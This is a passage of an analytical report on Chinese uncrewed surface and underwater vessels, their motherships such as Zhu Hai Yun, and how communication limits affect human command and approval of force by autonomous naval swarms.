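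Sharing conclusions instead of measurements reduces the number of messages further, but it can lead the group to overestimate how likely it is that a submarine is present. Suppose the odds that a faint noise is a submarine start at 1 to 100, and a detection by one vehicle multiplies them by 20, to 20 to 100, or a probability of about 17 per cent. A second, independent detection raises the odds to 400 to 100, or 80 per cent. But if the second vehicle only passes on the first one's report, and the software counts it as new evidence, the estimate also rises to 80 per cent when it should still be 17. Designers can prevent this by labelling each report with the vehicle that made the original measurement. An officer who sees only "submarine, 80 per cent, two vehicles agree" cannot tell whether the reports were labelled this way.

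That officer may also see the result late. *AUV-Based Side-Scan Sonar Real-Time Method for Underwater-Target Detection* (2023), by researchers at the Naval University of Engineering, the Dalian Naval Academy and Wuhan University, starts from the fact that an AUV cannot send its sonar data back in real time over an acoustic link. Anyone who has to examine the images must therefore wait until the vehicle surfaces or returns. A vehicle that detects targets on board in real time can send people the result as a short label. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that poor communication forces control software onto the vehicle itself and also slows updates to the overall plan.

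A person can take part in the tracking only if the group maintains a communication link to the surface. Yu and colleagues describe an American example from 2016, in which a submarine launched a Bluefin-21 UUV, which released two smaller UUVs. A small aircraft, released from a float, then relayed messages between them and the submarine. Such a relay could get a report to a commander within minutes, but a group that has to stay hidden must do without it and report when it next surfaces.

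Vehicles in the group can often communicate much better with each other than with people. Over short distances they can use light instead of sound, so a group as compact as the one in the Xi'an pool could share whole sonar pictures while its commander received nothing. Li and colleagues list sea rescue, monitoring and the search for resources as uses of cooperative tracking, and for these a delay of a few hours in informing people is often acceptable. Their reference list also includes a 2019 paper on route planning for "an underwater target strike mission". In such a mission, the group could agree on a target and reach it before anyone ashore knew it had found one.

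## Motherships for boats and underwater vehicles

A mothership's main purpose is to take small vehicles to distant waters and bring them home. It can also bring the person making decisions closer to the swarm, because an underwater group that cannot communicate with shore may still be able to communicate with a ship a few kilometres away. China's best-known example is the research ship *Zhu Hai Yun*, which entered service in January 2023. In September and October 2026, analysts identified two much larger ships that probably carry uncrewed submarines.

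### What a mothership adds

By one account, the L30 patrol boat has a range of 220 nautical miles, so it could travel 110 from base but would then have to turn back at once. If a ship carries it to the patrol area, it can use all its fuel there. The crew can then lift it out, refuel and repair it, and send it off with new orders. They can also recharge an underwater vehicle's battery and copy its sonar images over a cable, which avoids the slow acoustic link.

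An ordinary ship can do some of a mothership's work. According to The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, Shanghai University's uncrewed boat *Jinghai-1* worked with a coast guard ship in 2013 to survey more than 20 islands and reefs in the South China Sea. A later boat, *Jinghai-3*, operated from a survey vessel between 2015 and 2017. A purpose-built mothership has room for many vehicles and has equipment that handles them faster.

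The ship can also relay messages. Acoustic links are fastest at short range, so a nearby ship can receive pictures that a distant one cannot. At 5 kilobits per second, the 100-kilobyte picture in the earlier example would take 2 minutes and 40 seconds to send. The ship can forward it by satellite, but if the officer who has to judge it is aboard, the decision does not depend on the satellite link. Li Jie may have had something like this in mind when he predicted that a mothership would control the swarm in combat. But the ship has to stay close to the vehicles, which gives an enemy a good idea of where to look for them.

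Recovering a swarm can take hours after the recall order is sent. If a ship has two lifting frames and each recovery takes 15 minutes, recovering 40 vehicles takes five hours. Until the last one is aboard, somebody has to keep track of those still in the water.

### *Zhu Hai Yun* and its observing system

*Zhu Hai Yun* belongs to the Southern Marine Science and Engineering Guangdong Laboratory in Zhuhai. The city government owns the laboratory and Sun Yat-sen University runs it, according to *Skirting the Shores*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The laboratory's director, Chen Dake, led the September 2020 trial of air, surface and underwater vehicles off Zhuhai.

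Three months after that trial, the laboratory signed a contract for a ship. In July 2021 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that construction had begun, and described the ship as the surface support platform for the Intelligent Mobile Ocean Stereo Observing System (IMOSOS). The ship is meant to carry dozens of vehicles to an area and release them in batches. The vehicles would then form a network suited to the task and observe a chosen target from the air, on the surface and underwater. The 2020 trial was probably an early test of this system without the ship, judging by the date, the place and Chen's role.

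*China Launches Drone Ship That Acts As A Mothership For More Drones* (Trevithick and Parken, 2022) describes IMOSOS as the ship's artificial intelligence. The Chinese account describes it as the whole observing system, including the ship. That account does not rule out that scientists aboard direct the network.

The China Ship Development and Design Center designed the vessel, and the Huangpu Wenchong yard in Guangzhou, part of the state shipbuilder CSSC, built it. CSIS says Yunzhou "helped design" it but doesn't specify how. Yunzhou may have worked more on the boats and their control system than on the hull. CSIS also names another CSSC body, the 704th Research Institute, as the builder, although it says the work took place at the Huangpu yard. The institute may have supplied equipment.

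The yard launched the ship on 18 May 2022, as Zheng reported in *New ocean research vessel launched in Guangzhou* (2022). It entered service on 12 January 2023. China Daily's *World's 1st smart unmanned vessel starts operations in Zhuhai* (2023) lists it as 88.5 metres long and 14 metres wide, with a displacement of about 2,000 tonnes and a top speed of 18 knots. According to Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*, it has an aluminium hull, diesel-electric propulsion and two A-frames for lifting equipment over the side, and people aboard can control the smaller craft.

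CSIS says that over 50 vehicles can survey an area 160 kilometres across at once, from 4,000 metres above the sea to 1,500 metres below it. Baird Maritime gives the width as 54 nautical miles (100 kilometres). Neither source describes a trial that achieved its figure.

At the larger figure, fifty vehicles spread evenly over a circle 160 kilometres wide would be about 20 kilometres apart, too far for direct radio between two small boats and near the limit of an ordinary acoustic link. Most vehicles could not communicate directly with their neighbours, so the network would depend on satellites or relay aircraft. An aircraft circling 400 metres above the ship could reach boats at the edge, but not a submerged vehicle. At that width, the system would suit scientific work that needs many simultaneous measurements better than tasks in which the vehicles have to react together.

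### Whether people sail on the ship

News reports have called *Zhu Hai Yun* unmanned, remotely controlled and autonomous, sometimes in the same report. Xie's *China's world-first drone carrier is a new 'marine species'* describes an unmanned ship that people can control remotely and that can navigate autonomously in open water. The state broadcaster CGTN also calls the ship unmanned in *China's first smart unmanned research ship reports for duty* (2023).

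As with smaller boats, "remotely controlled", "autonomous" and "unmanned" mean different things for ships. A remotely controlled or autonomous ship may still have people aboard. *Smart Shipping China* (吴, 邢 and colleagues, 2023), a report from Dalian Maritime University, gives two meanings even for "unmanned". It can mean that nobody operates or supervises the ship from its bridge or engine control room, although a crew may still be aboard, or that operators ashore run a ship with no crew.

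These overlap in a scenario from the European research project MUNIN, which the Dalian report summarises. As a cargo ship leaves port, the pilot turns a red handle from "Manned Bridge" to a setting for autonomous control or a remote bridge, then leaves by boat. Operators in Spain watch the ship. The bridge is now empty, but three people stay in the engine room for two days to finish maintenance.

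Part of the confusion over *Zhu Hai Yun* probably comes from translation. The Chinese term 智能型无人系统母船 means "intelligent mothership for unmanned systems", so "unmanned" describes the vehicles the ship carries. China Daily used the English version "intelligent unmanned system mother ship", in which "unmanned" could describe either the ship or the vehicles. The newspaper's headline shortened this to "smart unmanned vessel".

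The ship's certification also suggests that it carries a crew. Science and Technology Daily gives its class notation as i-Ship (No, R1, M, I). "No" matches its ability to navigate autonomously in open water, and R1 most likely means remote control with a crew aboard. *Review and prospect of remote control intelligent ships* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the China Classification Society's code has different requirements for ships with and without crew.

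More direct evidence comes from staff of the laboratory that owns the ship, who help to run it and co-wrote *Operational Management of Intelligent Unmanned Vehicle Carrier "ZHUHAIYUN"* (谭, 范 and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports too few people and too little experience of running such a ship, and describes efforts to train a professional team and take over the ship's management in stages. Some of these people may work ashore, and the abstract gives no crew number, but the laboratory evidently still needs people to run the ship.

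The ship's A-frame also suggests that people work on deck, since somebody normally has to attach lines and guide the load when an A-frame lifts a boat out of the sea. China Daily describes one sea trial in which the ship navigated fully autonomously for 12 hours without a break. The trial was also used to install and adjust core equipment. At 13 knots the ship would cover 156 nautical miles in that time. The trial is good evidence that software can steer the ship for half a day in open water, but research voyages last much longer. Trevithick and Parken thought a crew would probably take control in busy ports, either from aboard or remotely.

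People most likely sail on *Zhu Hai Yun* for its research voyages and let the software steer part of the time. None of these accounts gives the number of people on any voyage or shows that the ship has ever gone to sea with no one aboard.

### Research work and the voyage around Taiwan

China Daily reported that the ship would do surveying, observation, inspection and some sampling in its first year. Tropical Hainan's *World's First Intelligent Unmanned Mother Ship Zhuhaiyun Completes Mission* reports that it has since completed at least one expedition, which ended at Nanshan port in Sanya, Hainan. The article is undated but mentions the port's total for 2024, so the visit was probably in 2025 or later. It also claims that the ship's swarms make research "dozens to hundreds of times" more efficient. Fifty vehicles might achieve a gain in the dozens by taking measurements in fifty places at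 once, but a gain in the hundreds would need another explanation, which the article doesn't give.

The ship attracted the most attention when it circled Taiwan in November 2023. CSIS used ship-tracking data to reconstruct the ship's route and found that it passed close to the edge of Taiwan's contiguous zone, 24 nautical miles from the coast. Since 2015, only two other Chinese research ships had operated off Taiwan's east coast without appearing to be in transit or searching for minerals. One of them made a similar circuit in 2021 but stayed further out.

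CSIS thinks the route was carefully calculated and the voyage was probably more than a research mission, but says its real purpose is unknown. The ship could have gathered information on bases along the eastern coast, including the air bases at Hualien and Taitung. A drone at the advertised height of 4,000 metres would have had a clear view of that coast in good weather. CSIS does not report that the ship launched any vehicles, and tracking data show only where it went, not whether a person or the software was steering.

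CSIS's evidence linking *Zhu Hai Yun* to the armed forces varies in strength. A satellite picture from July 2022 shows the ship moored beside a navy corvette, but this is weak evidence because the shipyard builds both warships and civilian vessels. The state administration for defence science lists news of the ship under "military science and technology", which is stronger evidence. The US government has also blacklisted the 704th Research Institute for acquiring American equipment to support the PLA. These links show that the armed forces could easily access the ship's data and technology, but not that the navy directs its voyages.

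Analysts mostly describe military uses that the ship's equipment could have. CSIS notes that the side-scan sonar on the ship's vehicles can help find mines and submarines. Trevithick and Parken add that better seabed charts would help Chinese submarines, and that the ship could in theory coordinate swarms like Yunzhou's. According to a summary above Xie's article, the ship can reportedly "quickly intercept, besiege and expel" intruders. Yunzhou used almost the same words for its six fast boats in 2021, so the summary probably applies a description of those boats to the ship. The ship is a research vessel with a top speed of 18 knots and would have little chance of intercepting a speedboat.

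### Two ships for uncrewed submarines

*China's New Giant Submarine Drone Mothership* (Sutton, 2026) reported the first of the larger ships on 15 September, based on satellite images of the Hudong-Zhonghua yard in Shanghai. A month later, two short videos on Chinese social media showed tugs towing a second ship along the Pearl River in Guangzhou. *Second Possible Chinese UUV Mothership Appears in Guangzhou* (Luck, 2026) identified the location from a research centre in the background. Several tools for detecting AI-generated images suggested the videos were genuine, but Luck treated their authenticity as unconfirmed.

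Both ships have a large opening at the stern, like the dock of an amphibious landing ship but without a floor. Tall pillars stand on either side. The crew apparently places a vehicle on a cradle, lowers the cradle through the bottom of the ship, and lets the vehicle swim away. To recover it, they would reverse the process. The water is calmer below the hull, which may be one reason for the design. In waves 100 metres long, the water 10 metres down moves about half as much as at the surface.

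| | Shanghai ship | Guangzhou ship |
|---|---|---|
| Yard | Hudong-Zhonghua | Probably Guangzhou Shipyard International, now called COMEC |
| Length | About 205 metres (Sutton) | About 180 metres (Sutton) or 150 metres (Luck) |
| Lifting pillars | 12, about 17.5 metres tall | 6, about 26 metres tall |
| Hull | Sides slope inwards | Sides mostly vertical |
| Condition when first reported | Under construction | Afloat, without sensors or communications equipment |

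The later measurements come from Sutton's *Second Chinese Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (2026), published eight days after Luck's article. Their estimates for the second ship differ by 30 metres, which shows how rough such figures can be. Luck considers COMEC a plausible but unconfirmed builder, while Rogoway's *Second Chinese Submarine Drone Mothership Emerges* (2026) names the same yard without reservation.

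The evidence is best for the lifting gear. Sutton reported a large cradle beside the Shanghai ship, as did Trevithick (2026) in *New Evidence China Is Building A Massive Mothership For Drone Submarines*. ChinaTechNews' *China's Potential Mothership for Underwater Drones Sparks Speculation* (2026) summarises a separate examination of the ship by an imagery analyst for the South China Morning Post. The analyst thought the cradle was made to fit the opening and noticed that the opening had no floor.

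The cradle's intended cargo has to be inferred from its size. Sutton measures the slot at about 58 by 7 metres. The two uncrewed submarines in Naval News' *China Moves Two Super-Sized 'XXL' Uncrewed Submarines To South China Sea* are about 35 and 45 metres long, and China has tested them from floating docks off Hainan. Either would fit in the slot. In *China's Innovative new Uncrewed Submarine Mothership* (2026), Sutton estimates the Shanghai ship's hangar at about 95 by 17 metres, long enough for two of the longer vehicles end to end. If they are no wider than the slot, a second pair would fit alongside, so Sutton's upper estimate of four is reasonable. None of these accounts reports a vehicle aboard either ship.

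A floating dock has to flood completely to launch a vehicle, so nobody can repair another vehicle inside the dock at the same time. The new ships would keep the hangar dry while a vehicle goes in or out. Sutton expects the ships to serve as submarine tenders in port and to carry the vehicles within reach of their targets.

Honrada (2026) reports in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision* that Chinese military authorities had not commented officially and that nobody had fully ruled out a civilian or research use. In 2025 Chinese planners presented a civilian research ship with a similar lift, as part of a facility for studying life around cold seeps, where gas leaks from the seabed. That ship was smaller and carried its submersible on an open deck.

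Sutton finds a civilian explanation unconvincing because of the new ship's size and its covered hangar. The hangar is fairly weak evidence, since it would also protect research vehicles from the weather. The opening is stronger evidence, because it is far longer than a rescue or research submersible needs. A ship for uncrewed submarines is the best explanation of the images. But Sutton leaves open whether the Shanghai ship belongs to the navy or to a shipbuilder that will operate it for the navy, and its crew and orders are also unknown.

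### A ship that is easy to find

Honrada reports that experts consider such a large ship highly vulnerable to interception in a war. Analysts found the first one in satellite images before the yard had finished it, but a moving ship is harder to follow than one in dock. Sutton compares the Shanghai design to a very large car ferry, so it might be hard to pick out among merchant ships, although its lifting pillars would still identify it in a clear image.

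One reply is that the ship can stay well away. Sutton estimates that the submarines have a range of 10,000 nautical miles, enough to reach a target 5,000 nautical miles from the ship and return. At 5 knots, the outward journey would take nearly 42 days. But a ship that far away would serve more as a port than as a place for people to command the vehicle. The vehicle would leave the range of a 20-kilometre acoustic link in little more than two hours. After that, an officer aboard would have no better contact with it than an officer ashore, since both would have to wait for it to surface or raise an antenna.

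This reply applies less easily to *Zhu Hai Yun*, because many of its vehicles are small and have to stay within reach. The ship would also be open to jamming if people steered it from shore. An American think-tank analyst made this point in the South China Morning Post's *Does China's new drone mother ship have potential as a military vessel?*, saying that every other unmanned vessel has the same weakness. A crew on the bridge could keep control of the ship during jamming but might lose contact with the vehicles.

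A second option is to launch the submarines before the fighting starts. Sutton suggests that China might send them towards the American west coast during a period of tension. Losing the mothership after that would not prevent the attack. But the submarines would carry orders written in peacetime, and people would have to reach them if the crisis ended without a war.

A submerged mothership would be much harder to find. TWZ's *Giant Uncrewed Submarine Put Forward By Chinese Shipbuilder* describes a CSSC concept for a large uncrewed submarine that could lay mines, attack ships or carry smaller underwater vehicles. It would have nobody aboard, so it could not bring a human decision-maker closer to the swarm.

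### Where the deciding person sits

The person responsible for a swarm could work ashore or on the mothership, or could have no further role once the vehicles leave. The table shows which of the four human functions would remain after a failure. "The old task continues" means the vehicles keep following their last orders, which nobody can change.

| Who decides after launch | If the link to the vehicles fails | If the mothership is lost |
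|---|---|---|
| A person ashore | The old task continues. Nobody can approve force, supervise or stop the vehicles | The result is the same for vehicles that relied on the ship as a relay. The person can still direct boats with their own satellite link, and underwater vehicles when they surface |
| A person on the mothership | The old task continues. Nobody can approve force, supervise or stop the vehicles | The old task continues, unless somebody ashore has the authority and a link to take over |
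| Nobody | The old task continues, as planned | The old task continues, but the vehicles have no ship to return to |

Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle to control from shore than distance. In October 2019, a Wuhan team working in the Netherlands steered a 7-metre model ship on a lake in Wuhan, about 8,500 kilometres away, according to Wang and colleagues. But they warn that a ship far out at sea may be unable to send smooth live video, and suggest sending data from which a computer ashore can rebuild the scene in three dimensions. That may be enough for avoiding other ships, but an officer approving an attack would need to know how much of the scene came from a camera and how much the software had filled in.

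Wang and colleagues also say that a remotely controlled ship that loses its link should repeat its last usable command for a set number of control intervals, then follow a safety procedure or make its own decisions. A ship at 18 knots that repeated the command for ten half-second intervals would travel about 46 metres in that time. They discuss cargo ships, for which stopping or steering clear of others is usually a sensible fallback. An armed vehicle making its own decisions could also decide whether to attack, so designers would have to prevent it from making that decision separately.

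A person on the mothership has an advantage over one ashore when only the ship's link to shore fails. If the ship can still reach its vehicles, all four functions continue. The officer aboard must have the authority to use them, because a commander who must ask headquarters before every attack is no better off than one ashore. If the ship is lost, the swarm could lose its commander, relay and place of recovery at once. A navy could reduce that risk by naming a successor ashore and giving each boat its own satellite link.

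If the plan requires no human decisions after launch, losing the communications link does not change it. People chose the area and the kind of target beforehand, and may have approved force in advance, but without the link they cannot withdraw that approval if the situation changes. Sinking the mothership would not necessarily stop the vehicles, and might destroy the only means of calling them back.

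The fallback instructions therefore matter as much as where the officer sits. Returning to the mothership is a sensible instruction for a vehicle that has lost contact, but it fails if the ship has sunk. Designers could add a second meeting place and a time limit after which the vehicle may no longer use its weapons. The time limit needs only a clock, so it would still work if both the link and the ship were lost.

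## Boats and large underwater vehicles seen in service

Since September 2025, the Chinese navy has paraded crewless boats and large underwater vehicles through Beijing and taken mine-hunting boats on exercise. Civilian developers have meanwhile sent single vessels to sea for days at a time. These systems are further along than those tested only in simulations or pools. But most outside knowledge of the naval ones comes from photographs, which can't show what a vessel would do after losing contact.

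### The Beijing parade of September 2025

On 3 September 2025, trucks carried an "unmanned maritime combat formation" past Tiananmen Square. Domino Theory's *Are China's New Underwater Drones the Future of Naval Warfare* reported two HSU100 underwater vehicles at the front and four AJX002s at the rear. Naval News' *Chinese Military Parade Details New Naval Missiles, Drones* (2025) reported that two boats with no published name travelled between these two groups.

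Guiyang Evening News (2025) printed the official description, which credits the formation with 隐蔽布放封锁 (covert deployment and blockade), 自主探测识别 (autonomous detection and identification) and 集群组网攻击 (networked swarm attack). The description uses "autonomous" for detection and identification but not for attack, and the phrase about attack does not indicate who approves it. Because the list covers the whole formation, including a mine-laying system, it does not show that any one vehicle can do all three.

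English versions make this less clear. Defence Blog's *China displays new unmanned warships* applies the whole list to the surface boats. Guo's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* uses the phrase "independent target identification", but the Chinese text has no word for "target". The Chinese wording would fit both software that tells a mine from a rock and software that picks out a warship.

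The parade did not test the caption's claim about what the vehicles are for. Some exhibits may not have been working equipment, since Naval News thought the HQ-10 missile launchers in the same parade were rather crude mock-ups. Defence Blog, citing Chinese state media, reports that the boats had successful sea trials but gives no results. The evidence is better for the underwater vehicles. Naval News' *What The World Is About To Learn About China's Extra-Large Underwater Drones* (2025) says they are likely to be models that satellites had already photographed on trial in the South China Sea and near Dalian.

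That article used the tank transporters in rehearsal pictures for scale and estimated that both types are about 18 to 20 metres long. The AJX002 is 1 to 1.5 metres across. The other type is about twice as wide, which gives it roughly four times the volume for batteries, fuel and equipment. Lifting lugs on the AJX002 show that a crane lowers it into the water, so launching it requires a port or a large ship.

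The role of each type is less certain. Naval News takes the HSU100 for a surveillance vehicle because it has a long sonar array on its flank and masts that rise from a hatch. It reports that the official commentary gave the AJX002 a mine-laying role. An AFP report on SpaceWar reverses the roles, perhaps because it mixed up "the former" and "the latter", and the masts and sonar support Naval News's account. But nobody can tell from a closed hull whether it holds mines, batteries or nothing. The count is also uncertain. In a note accompanying Geo News' *Beijing's war technology on parade* (2025), Reuters explains that it counted equipment from state television footage, that its identifications are "probable but not confirmed", and that it may have miscounted some vehicles.

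### The boats at sea in 2026

A video that spread on Chinese social media in late July 2026 shows several small boats in naval camouflage racing in formation near the coast. A commentary on China.com (2026) identifies them as the boats from the parade and puts their full displacement at 30 to 40 tonnes. It infers from their number that the type has passed the prototype stage and is entering mass production and service.

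The film shows several boats of one type, which is reasonable evidence that more than a prototype or two has been built. But the commentary describes the outing as an intensive sea trial, which navies usually carry out before they rely on a new type. The film is very weak evidence of swarming, because the commentary also says the boats can switch between crewed and uncrewed operation. Crews routinely keep formation at speed, so the film would look the same with a helmsman in every boat.

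Sources also differ on the boat's purpose. The commentary calls it a combat boat. Naval News noticed a winch at the stern for mine-clearing gear and thought the autocannon on the bow was for self-defence.

In *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)*, Sutton (2026) published clearer images of a second, somewhat smaller type in October. They show it on exercise beside the Type 529, an older inshore minesweeper that also works without a crew. Of all these pictures, they come closest to showing routine naval service, because the navy already uses the Type 529. Sutton expects the new type to replace it one for one.

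The Type 529 is radio-controlled, according to Naval News, so the Chinese navy was sweeping mines without crews before anyone described its boats as autonomous. The replacement may be much more autonomous, or a person may still steer it by remote control with a better camera. The replacement and the parade boat both have a cockpit for an optional crew, which Sutton considers standard and pragmatic for this kind of vessel. A crew could take the boat out through a busy harbour and climb off before it enters a minefield.

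Both types have a stern frame that can lower a towed sonar, sweeping gear or AUVs. Either could therefore act as a small mothership for AUVs, but the pictures do not show a boat launching them or whether the vessels on exercise exchanged any data.

| Visible in the images | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | People can steer from aboard | Whether anyone was aboard |
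| Remote weapon station | The gunner need not stand at the gun | Where the gunner sits, and whether the gun can fire without one |
| Masts on the HSU100 | It can communicate near the surface | How often it does, and whether it must ask before acting |
| Sonar array | It can listen over a wide area | Whether software or a person identifies the sound |
| Several identical boats | More than one exists | The total built, and whether they coordinate |

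*China's New Trimaran Submarine* (Sutton, 2026) reported a three-hulled submersible with 16 missiles, seen in a satellite image. According to *China Tests Unique Trimaran Submersible With 16 Missile Tubes* (Fox and Lion, 2026), the vessel was on test at Huludao, a consultant estimated its submerged displacement at about 900 tonnes, and China has not acknowledged it. An analyst infers that it has no crew. It apparently has to surface to launch, which would put it within reach of a satellite link when a person might need to approve the launch. A satellite image cannot show whether its designers use that opportunity for human approval.

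羅 and 陳 (2026), in *Assessing the Progress of China's Underwater Warfare*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, judge that China has moved from testing underwater drones to deploying them for combat. Naval News wrote after the parade that the scale of deployment remained uncertain, and that still seems the safer reading for the large underwater vehicles. Nobody has published pictures of an HSU100 or AJX002 on an operational patrol, though a vehicle built to avoid detection would be hard to photograph.

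### Ten days between Zhoushan and Sanya

A civilian company's vessel made the longest of the recent voyages. China Daily's *Unmanned vessel sets milestone* (2026) reports that a 100-ton vessel developed by Beikun Intelligence sailed from Zhoushan, near Shanghai, to Sanya on Hainan island and back. It covered 4,206 kilometres in 248 hours, an average of about 9 knots, and steered itself for 96.57 per cent of the time. It met high seas, thick fog and busy shipping lanes. It was a single vessel, so the voyage provides no evidence about swarms.

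The remaining 3.43 per cent comes to about eight and a half hours. If people steered for two hours each time the vessel left or entered port, four harbour passages would account for nearly all of it, and the software would have steered on the open sea without help. A hundred five-minute interventions would take almost as long, but would mean that somebody had to take over from the software about ten times a day. The number of interventions and the reason for each would be much more informative than the percentage.

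It is also unclear from the percentage who was watching. An engineer could have followed the vessel by satellite, from an escort or from its own bridge without touching the controls, and the figure would be the same. Supervision would have been practical. Beikun's Sun Qiyu told the newspaper that the vessel can start to avoid other ships within 3.7 kilometres and always stays at least 0.55 kilometres away from them. Against a ship approaching head-on at 15 knots, 3.7 kilometres gives about five minutes, which is enough time for a person with a working link to look at a picture and take over.

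Independent witnesses make such claims easier to trust. The China Classification Society witnessed one of the shorter voyages that Lou and colleagues draw on, the JARI-USV's 100-kilometre voyage in 2021. They name no witness for the 1,000-kilometre voyage in 2024. Beikun has also made considerable progress since its earlier 200-tonne vessel, which spent three hours on two preset routes during its first voyage, as South China Morning Post's *China's AI drone vessel takes maiden voyage, passes first sea trial* reports.

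Long voyages are slower and harder to follow under water than on the surface. Wong (2019) reports that a single AUV, the *Sea Whale 2000*, covered about 1,086 nautical miles in 37 days in the South China Sea. That is an average of 1.2 knots. Its developers did not disclose the route.

### *Blue Whale* and the month under water

Yunzhou, the maker of the boat swarms, also helped build *Blue Whale*, an 11-metre research vessel for studying typhoons. It travels fast on the surface and can dive to wait out a storm. It is meant to dive before the worst of the weather, surface in the storm's centre and fire small rockets that measure the atmosphere. The Jamestown Foundation, in an article about military boats, writes that it can stay submerged for over a month.

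That figure comes from the developers. *China launches pioneering high speed vessel*, in the Suriname Times, attributes it to Yunzhou. *The latest achievement of the National Natural Science Foundation of China's major instrument project* (Fang, 2025) gives about 30 days. Fang writes for the Second Institute of Oceanography, which leads the project, and dates the launch to 28 April 2025, whereas the Jamestown Foundation dates it to September. Mooring and sea trials were still to come, so the 30 days cannot have been measured on the finished vessel at sea.

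The team's own scientific paper gives lower figures, according to a summary in Ocean News' *New Unmanned Submersible Developed to Collect Typhoon Data and Improve Forecasting*. The craft can stay submerged on standby for up to 72 hours, a tenth of the advertised month, and its top surface speed is 23 knots, compared with Fang's 30 to 40. The larger figures may be design goals, or the month may assume that nearly everything aboard is switched off.

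According to the paper, *Blue Whale* can run under water at its top speed of 3 knots for about four hours. If that empties the battery, it could use on average only about 1/18 of the power it needs at top speed to last 72 hours, or 1/180 to last 30 days. Much of its equipment would have to be off, and the vessel is stationary in both cases. Four hours at 3 knots takes it only 22 kilometres, so it would not spend a month under water patrolling.

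Waiting underwater also cuts the vessel off from new instructions unless it surfaces or receives a message by sound. A typhoon forecast made three days ahead can easily be wrong by more than 100 kilometres, and a vessel that dived on the basis of that forecast would have to do one of these to learn of the error. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Firm Launches High Speed, Submersible, Autonomous Research Boat* (2025) reports that Yunzhou's head engineer told the press the vessel can plan its own route and schedule its own mission. Such planning helps only if the vessel has a current forecast.

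*Blue Whale* is a single prototype. Its developers describe it as the core of a larger observing system, so they intend it to work with other instruments, but none of these accounts describes several *Blue Whales* working together.

### What has to work with nobody aboard

**Sensing and steering.** An unmanned boat's software has to detect what a lookout would see. Lou and colleagues find that Chinese boats can already do this in open water and simple conditions. Rain, fog and spray on the camera make it much harder. Small objects such as buoys, nets and ropes are also difficult to detect, and radar software may discard them as clutter. Making the software more sensitive reduces the number of missed objects but produces more false alarms. Lou and colleagues suggest building some of a captain's experience into the software, so that it would, for instance, treat a dense patch of buoys as a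 fishing ground and steer round it.

Crewless vessels also struggle in rough seas, where waves can exert five to ten times the force of the rudder and engines, and the propeller may come out of the water. Experienced captains watch the waves and steer accordingly, but current systems have no good way to observe waves in real time. Lou and colleagues want crewless vessels to work routinely in sea state 5 (waves of 2.5 to 4 metres) and survive states 6 and 7.

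**Navigation.** Yan and colleagues cite the HUGIN Endurance, a Norwegian underwater vehicle that uses sonar and seabed maps to help keep its position error within 0.01 per cent of the distance travelled. Over 2,000 nautical miles, that is an error of up to about 370 metres. With a system ten times less accurate, the error could reach about 3.7 kilometres.

**Energy.** Thinking competes with travelling for the same energy. In a simple model, the range is

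R = E v / (P + k v³)

where E is the stored energy, v the speed, P the constant draw of the computers, sonar and other electronics, and k depends on the hull's resistance. The range is greatest when k v³ = P / 2, so at the best speed the electronics use two-thirds of the energy and propulsion only one-third. If better recognition software doubled P, the greatest possible range would fall by 37 per cent, even at the new best speed. Yan and colleagues accordingly want onboard computers that combine high performance with low power. Their figures for the American *Orca*, 6,500 nautical miles at 3 knots, imply a voyage of 90 days, and they give no comparable figures for the Chinese vehicles in the parade.

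On a voyage that long, something will probably break. Yan and colleagues argue that designers should build vehicles that tolerate faults and reorganise themselves, rather than try to guarantee that nothing fails. For example, a vehicle with three depth sensors can ignore one whose reading differs from the other two. Spare parts and the software to manage them add cost and complexity, and create new ways for the vehicle to fail.

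Continuing the mission after a fault may be the wrong response for an armed vehicle. If the sonar that distinguishes a warship from a ferry has degraded, the vehicle may still be able to navigate and launch a weapon. Someone has to decide before departure which faults cancel its permission to attack.

Testing cannot remove much of this risk. Yan and colleagues consider full-length trials too slow and expensive, and simulation an incomplete substitute. A simple calculation supports their view that trials are too slow. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle averages at least 20,000 hours between failures, a team needs about 60,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 250 days for ten vehicles running continuously. The 248-hour voyage to Sanya and back, even if nothing went wrong, would show with the same confidence only that the average is at least about 83 hours.

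Yan and colleagues want a large UUV to analyse what it detects, notice changes around it and reorder its tasks, despite poor sensing and limited computing power. They rate path planning, obstacle avoidance and formation travel at level 5 or 6 on the usual nine-level scale of technical readiness, where level 9 means proven in operation. They write that most other intelligent functions for underwater vehicles are still laboratory demonstrations or early prototypes.

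The university researchers' review appeared seven months after the parade and mentions both the HSU100 and the AJX002, so its caution is hard to reconcile with a caption about autonomous identification and networked swarm attack. The researchers may not know of secret results, or may not be free to publish them. But Chinese analysts cited by the Jamestown Foundation are similarly cautious about surface boats. They write that current swarms are not fully automated, still depend on remote control by microwave link, and may become uncontrollable if an enemy jams the link.

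Lou and colleagues think larger AI models could handle more complicated situations, but they also recommend developing ways for people to intervene in combat decisions because such models may make perception errors. People could intervene at any time on a boat with a working satellite link, but an HSU100 at depth would probably have to come up and raise a mast first.

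## What Chinese naval and engineering writers say about command

The caption at the Beijing parade advertised networked swarm attack but didn't include who would order one. Chinese naval engineers discuss that question fairly openly in their journals, and they disagree. Some leave the attack order to people on a crewed vessel, some expect people to supervise for as long as the machines need help, and some want software to prepare the officer's decision. Researchers at the navy's submarine academy argue that an underwater vehicle has to make its own torpedo-attack decisions.

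### Who the writers are

None of these writers speaks for the navy as a whole, though some work closer to its decisions than others. Ma Liang, a professor at the Navy Submarine Academy who specialises in launching weapons under water, wrote the 2023 torpedo paper with colleagues at the academy, supported by a defence innovation fund. The US Naval War College published a translation, *Discussion on the Requirements and Methods of Intelligent Decision-Making in Torpedo Attacks* (2024), with an introduction that begins with their affiliations.

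Qiu Zhiming, a specialist in shipborne weapons, belongs to the Naval Research Institute and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He and his colleagues wrote their 2023 article for an advisory project of the academy and ended it with recommendations, so it is closer to policy advice than most journal papers. Hu, who proposed moving a swarm's command centre, works in a Shanghai office that represents the navy's Equipment Department. Such offices usually deal with the companies that build naval equipment.

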